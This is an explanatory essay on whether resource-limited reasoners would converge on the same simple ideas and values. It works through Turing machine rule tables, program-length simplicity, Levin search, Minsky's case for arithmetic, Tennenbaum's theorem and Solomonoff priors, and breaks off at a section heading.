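# Would all resource-limited minds find the same simple ideas, and the same values?

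## What limits of time and memory do to a search for ideas

A resource-limited reasoner is any system that solves problems with finite time, memory and materials. Examples include people, octopuses, chess programs and any intelligent life on other planets. None of them can examine every possible idea, so each needs an order in which to try them. If these limits lead every reasoner to try simple ideas first, then minds with nothing else in common might still arrive at the same ones. The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) used this argument in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* to explain why people could hope to talk with aliens.

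Parts of the argument can now be stated exactly, because computer science has a precise model of rule-following and a precise measure of simplicity. It is harder to say whether the same pressure would also give minds the same values.

### Turing machines and rule tables

The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the model in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) to define what a person can calculate by following rules with pencil and paper. Turing replaced the person with a minimal computer, now known as a Turing machine. It has an endless paper tape, divided into squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a fixed number of states, which represent the person's state of mind. The current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, whether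 it moves one square left or right, and which state it is in next.

The full list of these instructions is the rule table, with one cell for each pairing of a state and a symbol. Here is a small example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, with two states and the symbols 0 and 1:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 0, move right, go to B | write 0, move right, go to B |
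| B | write 1, move right, go to A | write 1, move right, go to A |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. It writes 0, moves right and switches to state B, then writes 1, moves right and switches back to state A. Repeating these steps, it prints 010101 for ever. It always lands on a new square holding 0, so it never uses the right-hand column of the table. A cell in the table can also be empty, and a machine that reaches an empty cell halts.

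Turing defended the fixed number of states on the grounds that human memory is "necessarily limited". If a person had infinitely many states of mind, some would be so similar that the person would confuse them. People also can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. But Turing's model puts no limit on paper or working time, while a resource-limited reasoner has a limited supply of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some functions a Turing machine can compute in principle may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

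### How fast the possibilities grow

Suppose a reasoner tries every rule table. With two symbols and n states, a table has 2n cells. Each cell is either empty or holds one of 4n instructions (two symbols to write, two directions to move, n states to go to), so there are 4n+1 options per cell and (4n+1)^(2n) possible tables. Two states give 9^4, or 6,561 tables, and five states give 21^10, or about 16.7 trillion. At a million tables a second, a computer would take about 193 days to try all the five-state tables, about 1,900 years for the six-state tables, and more than nine million years for the seven-state tables.

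Much of this is duplication. Swapping the names of two states doesn't change what a machine does, and neither does filling in a table cell that the machine never reaches. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) had to deal with every five-state machine to prove how long one can run before halting. Their method fills in a cell only when the machine first reaches it, and leaves out machines whose tables have no empty cell, because these can never halt.

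| States | Possible rule tables | Tables left to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 61 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 5,417 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 858,909 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 181,385,789 |

Avoiding duplicates cuts the work at five states by a factor of about 92,000, which lets a search reach roughly two more states. But each added state still multiplies the work by something like 90 to 210, and the six-state list already has about 33 billion machines.

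Checking a single candidate can also take a long time. One five-state Turing machine runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting, others never halt, and no general procedure can tell which machines will halt. A reasoner that finished checking each candidate before starting the next could get stuck on the first one that never halts.

### Measuring simplicity

Counting states is a crude way to measure simplicity. The usual measure is program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given thing on a given machine. For example, one sentence can describe a floor of 10,000 black and white tiles laid in a chessboard pattern. If the tiler picked black or white by tossing a coin, the description has to list the tiles one by one.

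Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, make the same contrast with strings of digits. A one-line program with a loop can print ten thousand 1s in a row, but most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

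Program length also depends on the reference machine, the computer or language that runs the program. A trained cook can follow the instruction "Make a béchamel", but a beginner needs half a page. The digits of pi look patternless, yet they have a short program in any language that can express a method for computing them. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a proposal for measuring simplicity in a "language of thought", adds that people looking for patterns in a string probably don't have such a language available.

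The length of the shortest program that produces a given string depends on the programming language. But a program written in one general-purpose language, such as Java, will run in another, such as LISP, once someone adds a translator. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages therefore never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the string. The translator's length may hardly matter for a program of a million bits, but it may exceed the length of the very short programs that a limited reasoner can try.

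### Why short candidates come first

However much time a reasoner has, it must divide that time among infinitely many possible programs. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so the average L-bit candidate can get at most one part in 2^L of the time, which is about a thousandth at ten bits and a millionth at twenty. A reasoner can still favour a particular long candidate, as a person with a hint or an animal born with an instinct does, but it can't favour long candidates in general.

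Skipping the shorter strings and starting at twenty bits would save very little, because all the strings shorter than twenty bits together number slightly fewer than the twenty-bit strings alone. If every trial takes the same time, trying the shorter strings first at most doubles the work, and the search may end almost at once if one of them succeeds.

The computer scientist Leonid Levin turned this reasoning into a procedure. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, introduces it with the example of two methods for solving one problem, where nobody knows which is faster. Running both side by side at half speed until either succeeds takes at most twice as long as the faster method alone. Levin search runs all programs side by side in the same way. Infinitely many programs can't each get an equal share of the time, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share.

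*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a version for an ordinary computer, which runs one program at a time. The search proceeds in rounds, each with a budget of steps. When the budget is 16, every one-bit program runs for up to 8 steps, every two-bit program for 4, every three-bit program for 2 and every four-bit program for 1. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total within the budget. The computer checks each output against the problem. If none solves it, the computer doubles the budget, so every program's limit doubles and the five-bit programs get their first step.

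A program of l bits that needs T steps succeeds once the search budget reaches T times 2^l. If the program needs a thousand steps, that budget is about a million when it is ten bits long and about a trillion when it is thirty. Adding one bit raises the required budget exactly as much as doubling the running time, so even a very short program needs a large budget if it takes a billion steps. A reasoner short of time should therefore look for ideas that are both short and quick to use.

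Nobody solves everyday problems this way. Hutter acknowledges that the multiplying factor is far too large and that practical versions reduce it by reusing pieces of earlier solutions. People do something similar. Reuse gives the first discoveries a lasting influence, because each one shortens whatever the reasoner can build from it. Two reasoners that start with the same simple discoveries may therefore stay similar for a long time, but they may grow apart if their first discoveries differ.

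Levin search also requires a test for recognising success, which the searcher must supply. This requirement is minor when the problem is to factor a number, but serious when the subject is values, because what a reasoner wants seems more like the test than like anything the search finds.

### Three questions that people often run together

"Would all minds think alike?" can mean at least three things. One is whether limited reasoners would find the same abstract structures, with arithmetic as the standard example. The reasoning about short programs applies most directly to this question, because a small set of rules can generate an abstract structure without any reference to the reasoner's planet, body or history.

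Another question is whether resource-limited minds would divide the world into the same objects and causes. That depends partly on their surroundings and senses. A hiker might count forty trees in a stand of aspens, while a botanist who knows that the trunks share one root system counts a single organism. They use the same arithmetic but disagree about what to count. Minds that agreed on numbers might still divide the world so differently that they would find each other's descriptions very hard to follow, unless the world is structured so that some divisions take much less time and memory to use than others.

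To ask whether limited reasoners would want the same things, we need to distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with other goals. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone wants to do for its own sake but which prevents trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else. Listening to music is a final goal for someone who, when asked why they do it, can only answer that they enjoy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* follows a similar line of questioning, in which exercise is good because it promotes health, health is good because of something further, and at some point the answer has to be that something is simply good.

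Philosophers usually discuss that chain in terms of what is worth wanting. But whether reasoners would converge depends first on what they actually want, and an agent might have a final goal with no worth at all. Goals can also be the same in a sense and still conflict. Two people bidding for one house both want to own it, but only one of them can. Similarly, two minds that each valued their own survival above everything might be deadly enemies.

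Agreeing on one of these questions doesn't mean agreeing on the next. The two bidders agree about arithmetic and about which house is for sale, but that doesn't settle who should get it.

### Why the question about values matters

Mathematics is the most impressive example of agreement. If any capable mind would discover the same facts about prime numbers, perhaps it would also discover the same facts about right and wrong, and act on them. An unfamiliar intelligence, alien or artificial, would then become less alarming as it became more capable. This hope usually rests on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) counts moral realism among four directions from which to probe the opposing view.

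On that opposing view, minds converge only on tools. Minds with very different final goals would all find uses for arithmetic, planning and staying in existence, but would put them to different ends. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He argues that this could be true even if moral facts exist and would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, because an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

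So the two camps can agree about arithmetic, and even about whether there are moral facts, and still disagree about whether a mind that is good at solving problems would find those facts and be moved by them. Minds might also come to share values without any moral facts, because goals take up memory and working out what serves them takes time. Bostrom allows that a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold complex motivations, and that an agent might discard part of its goals if that part was unlikely to be worth storing. Evolution also selects among whole creatures, including their wants, so a want that a creature uses to judge success can itself be one of the candidates in evolution's search. Even if limits of time and memory favour some wants over others in that search, the favoured wants may not be kind.

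## Minsky's case that every intelligence would find the same arithmetic

Minsky's case rests on two principles, economics and sparseness. On economics, Minsky argues that a mind's power depends on how well it manages space, time and materials, so every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals, and remember the procedures that work. According to the sparseness principle, which concerns what a search can find, when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, those things tend to be identical.

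The argument needs both economics and sparseness. Every country with cars needs a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but some chose the left and others the right, because two equally simple rules work. If number systems were like that, every mind would need one, but different minds could have different ones. Minsky uses sparseness to rule this out. Sparseness alone wouldn't be enough either, because minds might all come across the same simple process and have no use for it.

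Minsky calls his arguments "very weak" before he begins. He suspects that some ideas about objects, causes and goals are as isolated as numbers, but arithmetic is the only example he works through.

### An experiment with small Turing machines

Minsky's main evidence for sparseness is an experiment he did with his student Daniel Bobrow. They wrote out the rule tables of Turing machines one by one and looked at what each did. The first few thousand showed only a few kinds of behaviour. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon fell into a loop. The few that did anything more interesting all made a row of symbols longer by one, over and over.

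Minsky called these counting machines "A-machines" and thought arithmetic would grow from them in any developing mind. A "B-machine" would do something similar, but not identical, to counting. He expected even the simplest B-machine to be so complicated that a mind would find many A-machines first.

Minsky doesn't say how many machines they ran, how many of them counted, what was on the tapes at the start or how they encoded the rules. Wolfram Science's *History [of Turing machines]*, a note to the physicist Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, gives some of these details. Around 1961 Minsky and others studied all 4,096 machines with two states and two symbols. Each machine's table has four cells, and each cell can hold any of eight instructions, so there are 4,096 tables with no empty cells. But some of Minsky's machines stopped, so his list must have included some way of halting,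 and it remains unclear exactly what was on it.

### A machine that counts

This two-state counting machine is small enough to run by hand:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | leave the 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move right, go to A | leave the 1, move left, stay in B |

It starts in state A on a tape full of 0s. Its first seven steps are:

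| Step | State | Square holds | What the machine does | Marks on the tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves left, goes to B | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves right, goes to A | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | moves right | 2 |
| 4 | A | 0 | writes 1, moves left, goes to B | 3 |
| 5 | B | 1 | moves left | 3 |
| 6 | B | 1 | moves left | 3 |
| 7 | B | 0 | writes 1, moves right, goes to A | 4 |

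The machine never halts. It runs back and forth over the row and adds a mark whenever it reaches an end. Each new mark takes one step more than the mark before, so the fifth appears at step 11 and the hundredth at step 4,951.

Counting is only the first step of arithmetic. In his 1997 paper *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, the physicist Max Tegmark lists seven axioms for the whole numbers. Two describe counting: zero doesn't come after any number, and different numbers have different successors. The rows of marks satisfy both. Four more define addition and multiplication. The last, induction, lets us conclude that something is true of every number if it is true of zero and carries over from each number to the next.

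The axioms for addition are short: a + 0 is a, and a plus the successor of b is the successor of a + b. So 2 + 2 is the successor of 2 + 1, which is the successor of 2 + 0. Since 2 + 0 is 2, counting on two steps gives 4. A mind that can already count needs only a few more rules like these to add, but nothing in the counting machine's table corresponds to them. Minsky's conclusion that a search through the simplest processes soon finds arithmetic "exactly" therefore goes beyond what the experiment showed.

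### A rival of the same size

A small change to the table gives a different way of counting. Let state B write 0 wherever it used to write 1, and keep everything else the same:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move left, go to B | leave the 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | leave the 0, move right, go to A | write 0, move left, stay in B |

From a blank tape, this machine counts in binary with the digits in reverse order, so the ones digit is on the left, followed by the twos and the fours. The tape shows 1 after two steps, 01 (two) after six, 11 (three) after eight and 001 (four) after fourteen. To carry, the machine moves right past the 1s in state A and turns the first 0 into a 1, then goes back in state B, turning the 1s it passes into 0s.

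Wolfram, in *Counter [Turing] machine*, describes a machine with this behaviour. Neary (2017), in *2-State 2-Symbol Turing Machines with Periodic Support Produce Regular Sets*, used symmetries to reduce the 4,096 tables for two-state machines to 378 cases and sorted those by behaviour. Nearly all of them either repeat themselves or sweep back and forth over a widening stretch of tape, but two are binary counters, like Wolfram's machine.

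Wolfram, in *Distribution of behavior [in Turing machines]*, reports that only 12 of the 4,096 machines avoid settling into repetition when started on a blank tape. Tracing these 12 by hand shows that eight sweep back and forth over a growing row, six of them leaving a solid row of marks, and that the other four of the 12 count in binary.

So a third of the interesting machines do something that Minsky's description leaves out. The binary counter's table is no bigger than the row-lengthener's, but the binary counter can count to a thousand in 3,988 steps, and its answer fits in ten squares. The row-lengthener takes 499,501 steps and fills a thousand squares. By Minsky's own economic principle, a mind short of time and memory should prefer the binary counter.

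Whether this refutes Minsky depends on what he means by "identical". A row of five marks looks nothing like 101, but we can translate every row into a binary numeral, and adding one to the row always matches adding one to the numeral. In that sense both machines have the same structure. Minsky needs this loose sense of "identical" because aliens probably won't write their numbers as we do. But then sparseness has to be a claim about structures, and simple machines can reach the same structure by different processes.

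Allowing for translation also weakens another argument that Minsky bases on sparseness. He argues that two people probably couldn't mean different things by "green" without ever noticing, because one meaning would be vastly more complicated than the other, and both people would have built the simpler one first. But suppose one person's experiences of green and blue are the reverse of the other's. Neither arrangement seems more complicated, so sparseness gives no reason to expect both people to have the same one.

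### Trying to bend arithmetic

Minsky also invites readers to build a slightly different arithmetic and see what goes wrong. Suppose we leave out 4. Counting now goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, and two steps on from 2 is 5, so 2 + 2 = 5. By the same method 5 + 5 = 9, because 5 is now the fourth number and 9 is the eighth. Everything that used to be true of 4 is now true of 5, and likewise for 8 and 9, so only the names have changed.

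We could instead keep all the old sums that don't involve 4 and declare that 2 + 2 = 5. Then (2 + 2) + 1 is 5 + 1, which is 6, but 2 + (2 + 1) is 2 + 3, which is 5. The total now depends on how we group the numbers, unless 5 and 6 are the same number.

Minsky's other suggestion is to make two numbers the same, for example 139 and 145. Subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 equals 3 as well as 9. Only the numbers from 0 to 5 are left, and counting past 5 returns to 0. Mathematicians call this arithmetic modulo 6. Minsky grants that such systems have some use in abstract mathematics but considers them useless for keeping track of real things.

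That is true of sheep. A shepherd with four sheep in one pen and five in another has nine, but arithmetic modulo 6 gives three. It is false of hours and weekdays, which are also real things that people keep track of. On a 12-hour clock, a five-hour journey that starts at nine ends at two, and ten days after a Monday is a Thursday.

Modular arithmetic is also simpler than ordinary arithmetic, because the complete addition table for the numbers modulo 2 has only four entries. A machine that loops through n steps is counting modulo n. For example, a machine that alternates between two states, printing 010101 forever, is counting modulo 2. Minsky and Bobrow saw more loops than anything else, and set them aside as uninteresting. So their search probably turned up many more modular counters than ordinary ones, and they selected the ordinary ones because they found those more interesting.

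Getting from 139 = 145 to 0 = 6 also requires subtraction. A mind that only adds and multiplies can set 139 equal to 145 and keep all the smaller numbers distinct. It then has 145 numbers, from 0 to 144, and the next number after 144 is 139 again. In this system 4 + 5 is still 9, and results differ from ordinary arithmetic only when they reach 145. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* describes structures made by merging numbers in this way, which logicians call collapse models. Setting 3 equal to 4 gives a much simpler example, with only none, one, two and many. This arithmetic is crude, but a creature that never needs to tell three things from four would lose nothing by using it.

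Other rivals keep all the numbers and change the operations. In max-plus arithmetic, "adding" two numbers means taking the larger, and "multiplying" them means adding them as usual. So 2 "plus" 3 is 3, and 2 "times" 3 is 5. Many familiar laws still hold. The order of the numbers doesn't matter in either operation, and 2 "times" (3 "plus" 4) is 6 whether or not we multiply out the brackets first. But subtraction fails, because 1 "plus" 3 and 2 "plus" 3 are both 3. Max-plus arithmetic is useful for timetables because a train that waits for two connecting trains can't leave until the later one arrives, and journey times add up along the route.

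As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days looking for numbers with three signs instead of two. He gave up, and later concluded that they don't exist. But there is a natural way to build them. With two signs, equal amounts of plus and minus cancel out. With three, equal amounts of all three cancel out, and the signs multiply in a cycle, so that the second sign times itself gives the third, and the second times the third gives the first. The resulting numbers, called the Eisenstein integers, obey all the usual laws of addition and multiplication. They form a triangular grid within the complex numbers, which Minsky counts as having four signs. This system contains the ordinary whole numbers unchanged, so it extends ordinary arithmetic without altering it. Still, Minsky's unsuccessful search shows that failing to find a system is weak evidence that none exists.

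### Too few small sets of rules

Minsky explains the isolation of arithmetic with a counting argument. A small set of rules can generate a vast world of consequences, but there are fewer small sets of rules than vast worlds, so most vast worlds don't come from any small set. If we slightly change a world that does, we can't expect an equally small change in its rules to produce the new world.

For example, consider functions that take four binary digits and return yes or no. There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, such functions. But there are only 1,023 programs shorter than ten bits, and each computes at most one function, so fewer than 1.6 per cent of the functions have a program that short.

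If the simple functions were scattered at random, they would be isolated. Each function has 16 neighbours that differ from it in a single answer, and the average number of those neighbours with a program shorter than ten bits would be only about 0.25.

The counting argument proves that simple functions are few, but not that they are far apart, and they tend to cluster. For example, one very simple function always answers no, and another answers yes only when all four bits are 1, so they differ in one answer out of sixteen. We can describe any neighbour of a simple function, meaning one that differs from it in a single answer, by giving the original program and adding "but reverse the answer to input number k". Picking out one input from sixteen takes four bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction itself, so the neighbours of a simple function are fairly simple too.

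Wolfram's survey of small machines offers evidence both for and against Minsky's case. Wolfram Science's *[One-sided] Turing machines* covers machines that take a number in binary, work on its digits and halt when they run off the right-hand end of the tape. Of the 4,096 two-state machines, 17 add one to their input and none add two. Of the 2,985,984 three-state machines, 8,934 add one, 14 add two and none add three. These counts favour Minsky, because a search through the machines would find adding one long before adding two or three.

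But the survey also found that pairs of machines computing almost the same function are quite common. Machines 1507 and 1511, for example, differ in a single instruction and agree on every input below 35 for which machine 1507 halts. For input 35, machine 1507 gives 1,023 and machine 1511 gives 63. Under the sparseness principle, we would expect such close neighbours to be rare.

Some rules are also very similar to ordinary addition. "Add as usual, except that 2 + 2 = 5" is a short rule that agrees with arithmetic almost everywhere. But under this rule, the total depends on how we group the numbers. This makes it unreliable for counting sheep, because the number of sheep doesn't depend on which pens the shepherd combines first.

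Arithmetic is rigid, then, because we require it to obey certain laws, and we require them because they are true of the things we count. Minsky comes close to conceding this when he says that the reason for the isolation is hard to make precise, because whether two ideas are similar depends on what we want to use them for. But if similarity depends on use, then usefulness explains much of what he credits to sparseness.

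### Tennenbaum's theorem

If we keep all the laws, arithmetic is isolated in a much stronger sense than Minsky claimed. Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, essentially the seven that Tegmark gives. Logicians call a structure that satisfies the axioms a model. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model. A non-standard model contains all of these and also further "numbers" that are larger than every ordinary one. Beings who used these numbers could add, multiply and prove theorems, and every axiom of Peano arithmetic would be true for them.

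In 1959 the American logician Stanley Tennenbaum showed that nobody could calculate in such a model. Button and Smith, in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem*, state that if a countable model of Peano arithmetic has computable addition, it has the same structure as the ordinary numbers. The same is true if its multiplication is computable. A countable model is one whose members can be put in a single endless list.

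The proof uses a sorting task that no program can carry out. Some programs halt and print 0, and others halt and print 1. Suppose a sorter could put every program into one of two boxes, with all the 0-printers in the left box and all the 1-printers in the right. Then someone could write a program that runs the sorter on its own code and prints 1 if the sorter puts it in the left box and 0 if the sorter puts it in the right. That program would be in the wrong box either way, so no such sorter exists.

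But a number can store a sorting if it is divisible by the nth prime exactly when program n belongs in the left box. An ordinary number can do this for any finite batch of programs, and in a non-standard model, one of the extra numbers does it for all the ordinary programs at once. To find out where program n belongs, we divide that number by the nth prime, which takes only repeated addition and a search that is sure to end. So a program for addition in the non-standard model would give us a program for the impossible sorting task.

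Minsky expected rivals to arithmetic to be vastly more complicated than arithmetic. For rivals that satisfy all the Peano axioms, the theorem shows that no program, however long, can do the sums. But the rivals in the previous sections don't satisfy those axioms. Modulo 6, zero comes after 5. In the system with 145 numbers, 138 and 144 have the same successor. In max-plus arithmetic, 3 "plus" 1 and 3 "plus" 2 are both 3, although adding a larger number should give a larger total. The theorem doesn't apply to any of these systems, and all of them are easy to compute.

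Finite systems can satisfy the axioms of Peano arithmetic in a logic that allows a statement to be both true and false. Nuno Maia (2019) discusses such models in *Tennenbaum's Theorem and Non-Classical Arithmetic*. Addition in them is computable. They contain contradictions, which most people would find unacceptable, but a mind that cared only about getting small sums right might never run into them.

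The theorem also depends on which operations we take as basic. In *How to Escape Tennenbaum's Theorem*, Pakhomov (2022) rewrote Peano arithmetic in different basic terms and found a computable non-standard model of the new version. The two versions are equivalent in the sense that we can define the terms of each using the terms of the other, just as we can define "the next number after x" as x + 1.

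The trick starts by treating numbers as finite sets. Pakhomov then replaces the relation "x is a member of y" with a relation between x, y and z, chosen so that x is a member of y exactly when the new relation holds for every z. A program can check the new relation for any particular x, y and z, but to find out whether x is a member of y, it might have to check infinitely many values of z. Addition in this model is still uncomputable, as Tennenbaum's theorem requires, so a mind that needs to add could not use the model.

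Duarte Maia (2026), in *Escaping Tennenbaum's Theorem and a Strong Jump Inversion Theorem*, showed that the same escape works if we add to Peano arithmetic all the true statements up to any fixed level of logical complexity. But Pakhomov had already proved that if we add every true statement about the numbers, the resulting theory has no computable non-standard model, however we choose the basic terms.

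Some philosophers have hoped that Tennenbaum's theorem could explain how people have the ordinary numbers in mind rather than a non-standard model. Button and Smith reply that this explanation is circular. The theorem uses the idea of a computable function, which is one where a machine can work out each answer in a finite number of steps, so anyone who understands the theorem must already understand "finite number". Appealing to what people can do in practice doesn't help either, because they can only add numbers of manageable size.

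Circularity matters less for Minsky's question, because we only want to work out which systems aliens could calculate with, not how they first grasped the idea of a finite number. The point about practice matters more, because a resource-limited reasoner will only ever do finitely many sums, and those sums fit ordinary arithmetic and a collapse model with a high enough ceiling equally well. But ordinary arithmetic has shorter rules, since they don't have to include a value for the ceiling. A preference for simple ideas therefore gives a reason to choose ordinary arithmetic that neither usefulness nor Tennenbaum's theorem can provide.

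### Tegmark's roads to the integers

Tegmark reaches a conclusion much like Minsky's with a different argument. He imagines any mind, whether a carbon-based life form or a computer program, listing the theorems of a formal system. His example is Boolean algebra, the logic of "not" and "or". After blindly applying the rules for a while, the mind would notice patterns and invent abbreviations to save effort, including one for "and". It would probably discover truth tables, which automate the job. It might also find it useful to count the "not"s in long strings of them and to tell odd numbers from even ones.

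Tegmark concludes from examples like this that "all roads lead to the integers". He thinks any kind of self-aware being would probably discover Boolean algebra, the whole numbers and the complex numbers, and that humans probably haven't overlooked anything equally basic.

Tegmark's argument is closer to Minsky's economics principle than to his sparseness principle. Tegmark's imaginary mind finds numbers because they save it work, but he doesn't argue that nothing else could save as much. In his example, arithmetic modulo 2 would be enough, because an even number of "nots" cancels out and an odd number leaves a single "not". The mind would need ordinary counting only for something else, such as tracking the length of its formulas.

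However, Tegmark does give a clear case of isolation. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and there are infinitely many finite ones. Tegmark considers adding a third operation, which must relate to addition in the same way that addition relates to multiplication. The resulting "double fields" are rare. Apart from a trivial example with three elements, there is just one for each prime of the form 2^n − 1. If we add a fourth operation in the same way, no finite system meets the requirements.

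As with the wrong sum 2 + 2 = 5, the laws rule out the alternatives. Each added law leaves fewer candidates, until only a few remain or none. Two minds that searched in very different ways would therefore end up with the same few systems, provided they wanted the same laws.

### Complicated ideas

Minsky writes that sparseness "has to fail" at some point, because complicated things can have all kinds of variations and alternatives. Wolfram's survey shows how soon the variety grows. The two-state machines compute 351 different functions, and the three-state machines compute about 36,392, roughly a hundred times as many.

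Minsky guesses that a few other ideas are simple enough for nearly every mind to find, including utility, linear approximation and simple program-like processes. He thinks these could help people and aliens arrange trade. But he warns against judging how simple an idea is by how easy it feels to us. Standing on two feet feels easy because very complex machinery in the brain handles it, and some aliens might be astonished that anyone can do it.

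## Simplicity priors and how far two limited reasoners must agree

A search like Minsky's can stop at the first program that works. Prediction is harder because many programs fit what a reasoner has seen so far but give different predictions about what comes next. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting all of them by length. The theory that grew out of his proposal gives a numerical limit on how much two reasoners with different ideas of simplicity can disagree.

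### Solomonoff's prior

A simplicity prior gives hypotheses with shorter programs more weight before any evidence comes in. In Solomonoff's version, a program's weight is 2 to the minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves it. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the prior probability of a string x:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x

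M(x) is also the chance that the reference machine prints something beginning with x when it is fed the results of fair coin tosses instead of a program. A particular 12-bit program has a 1 in 4,096 chance of coming up. *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity* (2024) describes how to estimate such chances for short strings by running every Turing machine of a given size and counting the outputs.

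To predict the next bit, the reasoner keeps the programs that fit the data and compares the total weight of those that predict 0 with the total weight of those that predict 1. Say it has seen 01010101, and only two programs fit. A 12-bit program alternates for ever, while a 20-bit program alternates for eight bits and then prints only 1s. The shorter program weighs 256 times as much, so the reasoner expects a 0 with probability 256/257, or about 99.6 per cent. But it still keeps the longer program, and will rely on it if the next bit is a 1.

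### Why nobody can compute it

To compute M(x), a reasoner would have to know which programs ever print something beginning with x. No general procedure can determine this, just as none can determine which machines will halt. The reasoner can keep running more programs for longer, adding each program's weight once it prints such an output. The total approaches M(x) from below, but the reasoner never knows how large the remaining gap is.

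Predictions are even harder to approximate. A prediction is one of these totals divided by another, and since both keep rising, the prediction can rise or fall. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that a reasoner can't be sure that further computing has brought its prediction closer to the right value.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found a more general obstacle in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a sequence that it never predicts better than chance. Each bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below a half, and 0 otherwise. A program can generate this sequence by running a copy of the predictor and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Every real reasoner therefore has patterns that it will never learn. Solomonoff's prior eventually learns every sequence that a program can generate, so no program can compute the prior.

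### A 100-bit translator

The weights depend on the reference machine because program lengths do. But by the invariance theorem, a string's shortest programs on any two general-purpose machines differ in length by no more than the length of a translator between the machines' languages, such as one between Java and LISP. If the translators for the two directions differ in length, the limit is the length of the longer one.

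Suppose the translator is 100 bits long in each direction. A hypothesis that takes 20 bits on V then takes at most 120 bits on U, since U can run the translator followed by V's program. So one reasoner may give the hypothesis a weight of 2^−20, about one in a million, while the other gives it as little as 2^−120, which is smaller by a factor of 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. If a second hypothesis is 100 bits shorter on U than on V, the reasoners' odds between the two hypotheses can differ by a factor of 2^200.

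A hundred bits is a modest figure. It is about a dozen characters of ordinary computer text, and few people could write a translator between two programming languages in that space.

### How evidence wears the difference down

Such an enormous factor matters much less than its size suggests. Suppose a program that is 20 bits long on the reasoner's machine generates the data. The weights of all the programs initially add up to at most 1. At each step the reasoner predicts whichever bit has more weight behind it. If the prediction is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight also got it wrong, and the reasoner discards them. The true program is never discarded and has weight 2^−20, so the total can halve at most 20 times, and the reasoner makes at most 20 wrong predictions however long the sequence runs.

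A second reasoner whose machine needs 120 bits for the same program makes at most 120 wrong predictions. The two reasoners disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so if they watch the same sequence, their predictions can differ at most 140 times, even if the sequence never ends.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a bound that takes account of how confident the predictions are. The reasoner's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the bit that came next. Over the whole sequence, these errors add up to at most K × ln 2, where K is the length of the true program in bits. The limit is about 14 for a 20-bit program and 83 for a 120-bit one. When the data come from a random process, the expected total of a squared measure of the gap between predicted and true probabilities is also at most K × ln 2.

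As an example with chance events, suppose one reasoner starts out thinking a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, while another favours the fair coin by 2^100 to 1. Each toss that lands heads doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. After ten heads in a row, the first reasoner favours the two-headed coin by about a thousand to one. The second reaches the same odds after 110 heads in a row.

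This argument doesn't require the true program to be especially simple. Sterkenburg stresses that the prior succeeds because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and doubts that a preference for simplicity adds anything. But the weights must add up to no more than 1, so no prior can give much weight to more than a few hypotheses. Hutter shows that switching to any other prior that is simple to specify improves the bound by at most a constant. So a reasoner that gives weight to every computable hypothesis has a reason to start with short programs, even if the world isn't especially simple.

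The bound limits the number of mistakes but not their timing. A reasoner might predict a million bits correctly and then get the next ten wrong. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a bound on future mistakes that is roughly the amount of additional information the reasoner would need to identify the true process, given what it has already seen.

The reasoners must also see the same data. This is safe to assume when they only observe, but an agent's actions affect what it sees. Someone convinced that a mushroom is deadly will never eat it, and so will never learn if they are wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose its actions, because a bad reference machine can drastically distort its behaviour. Two agents might therefore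 differ forever because each avoids the experience that would correct it.

### The objection from language

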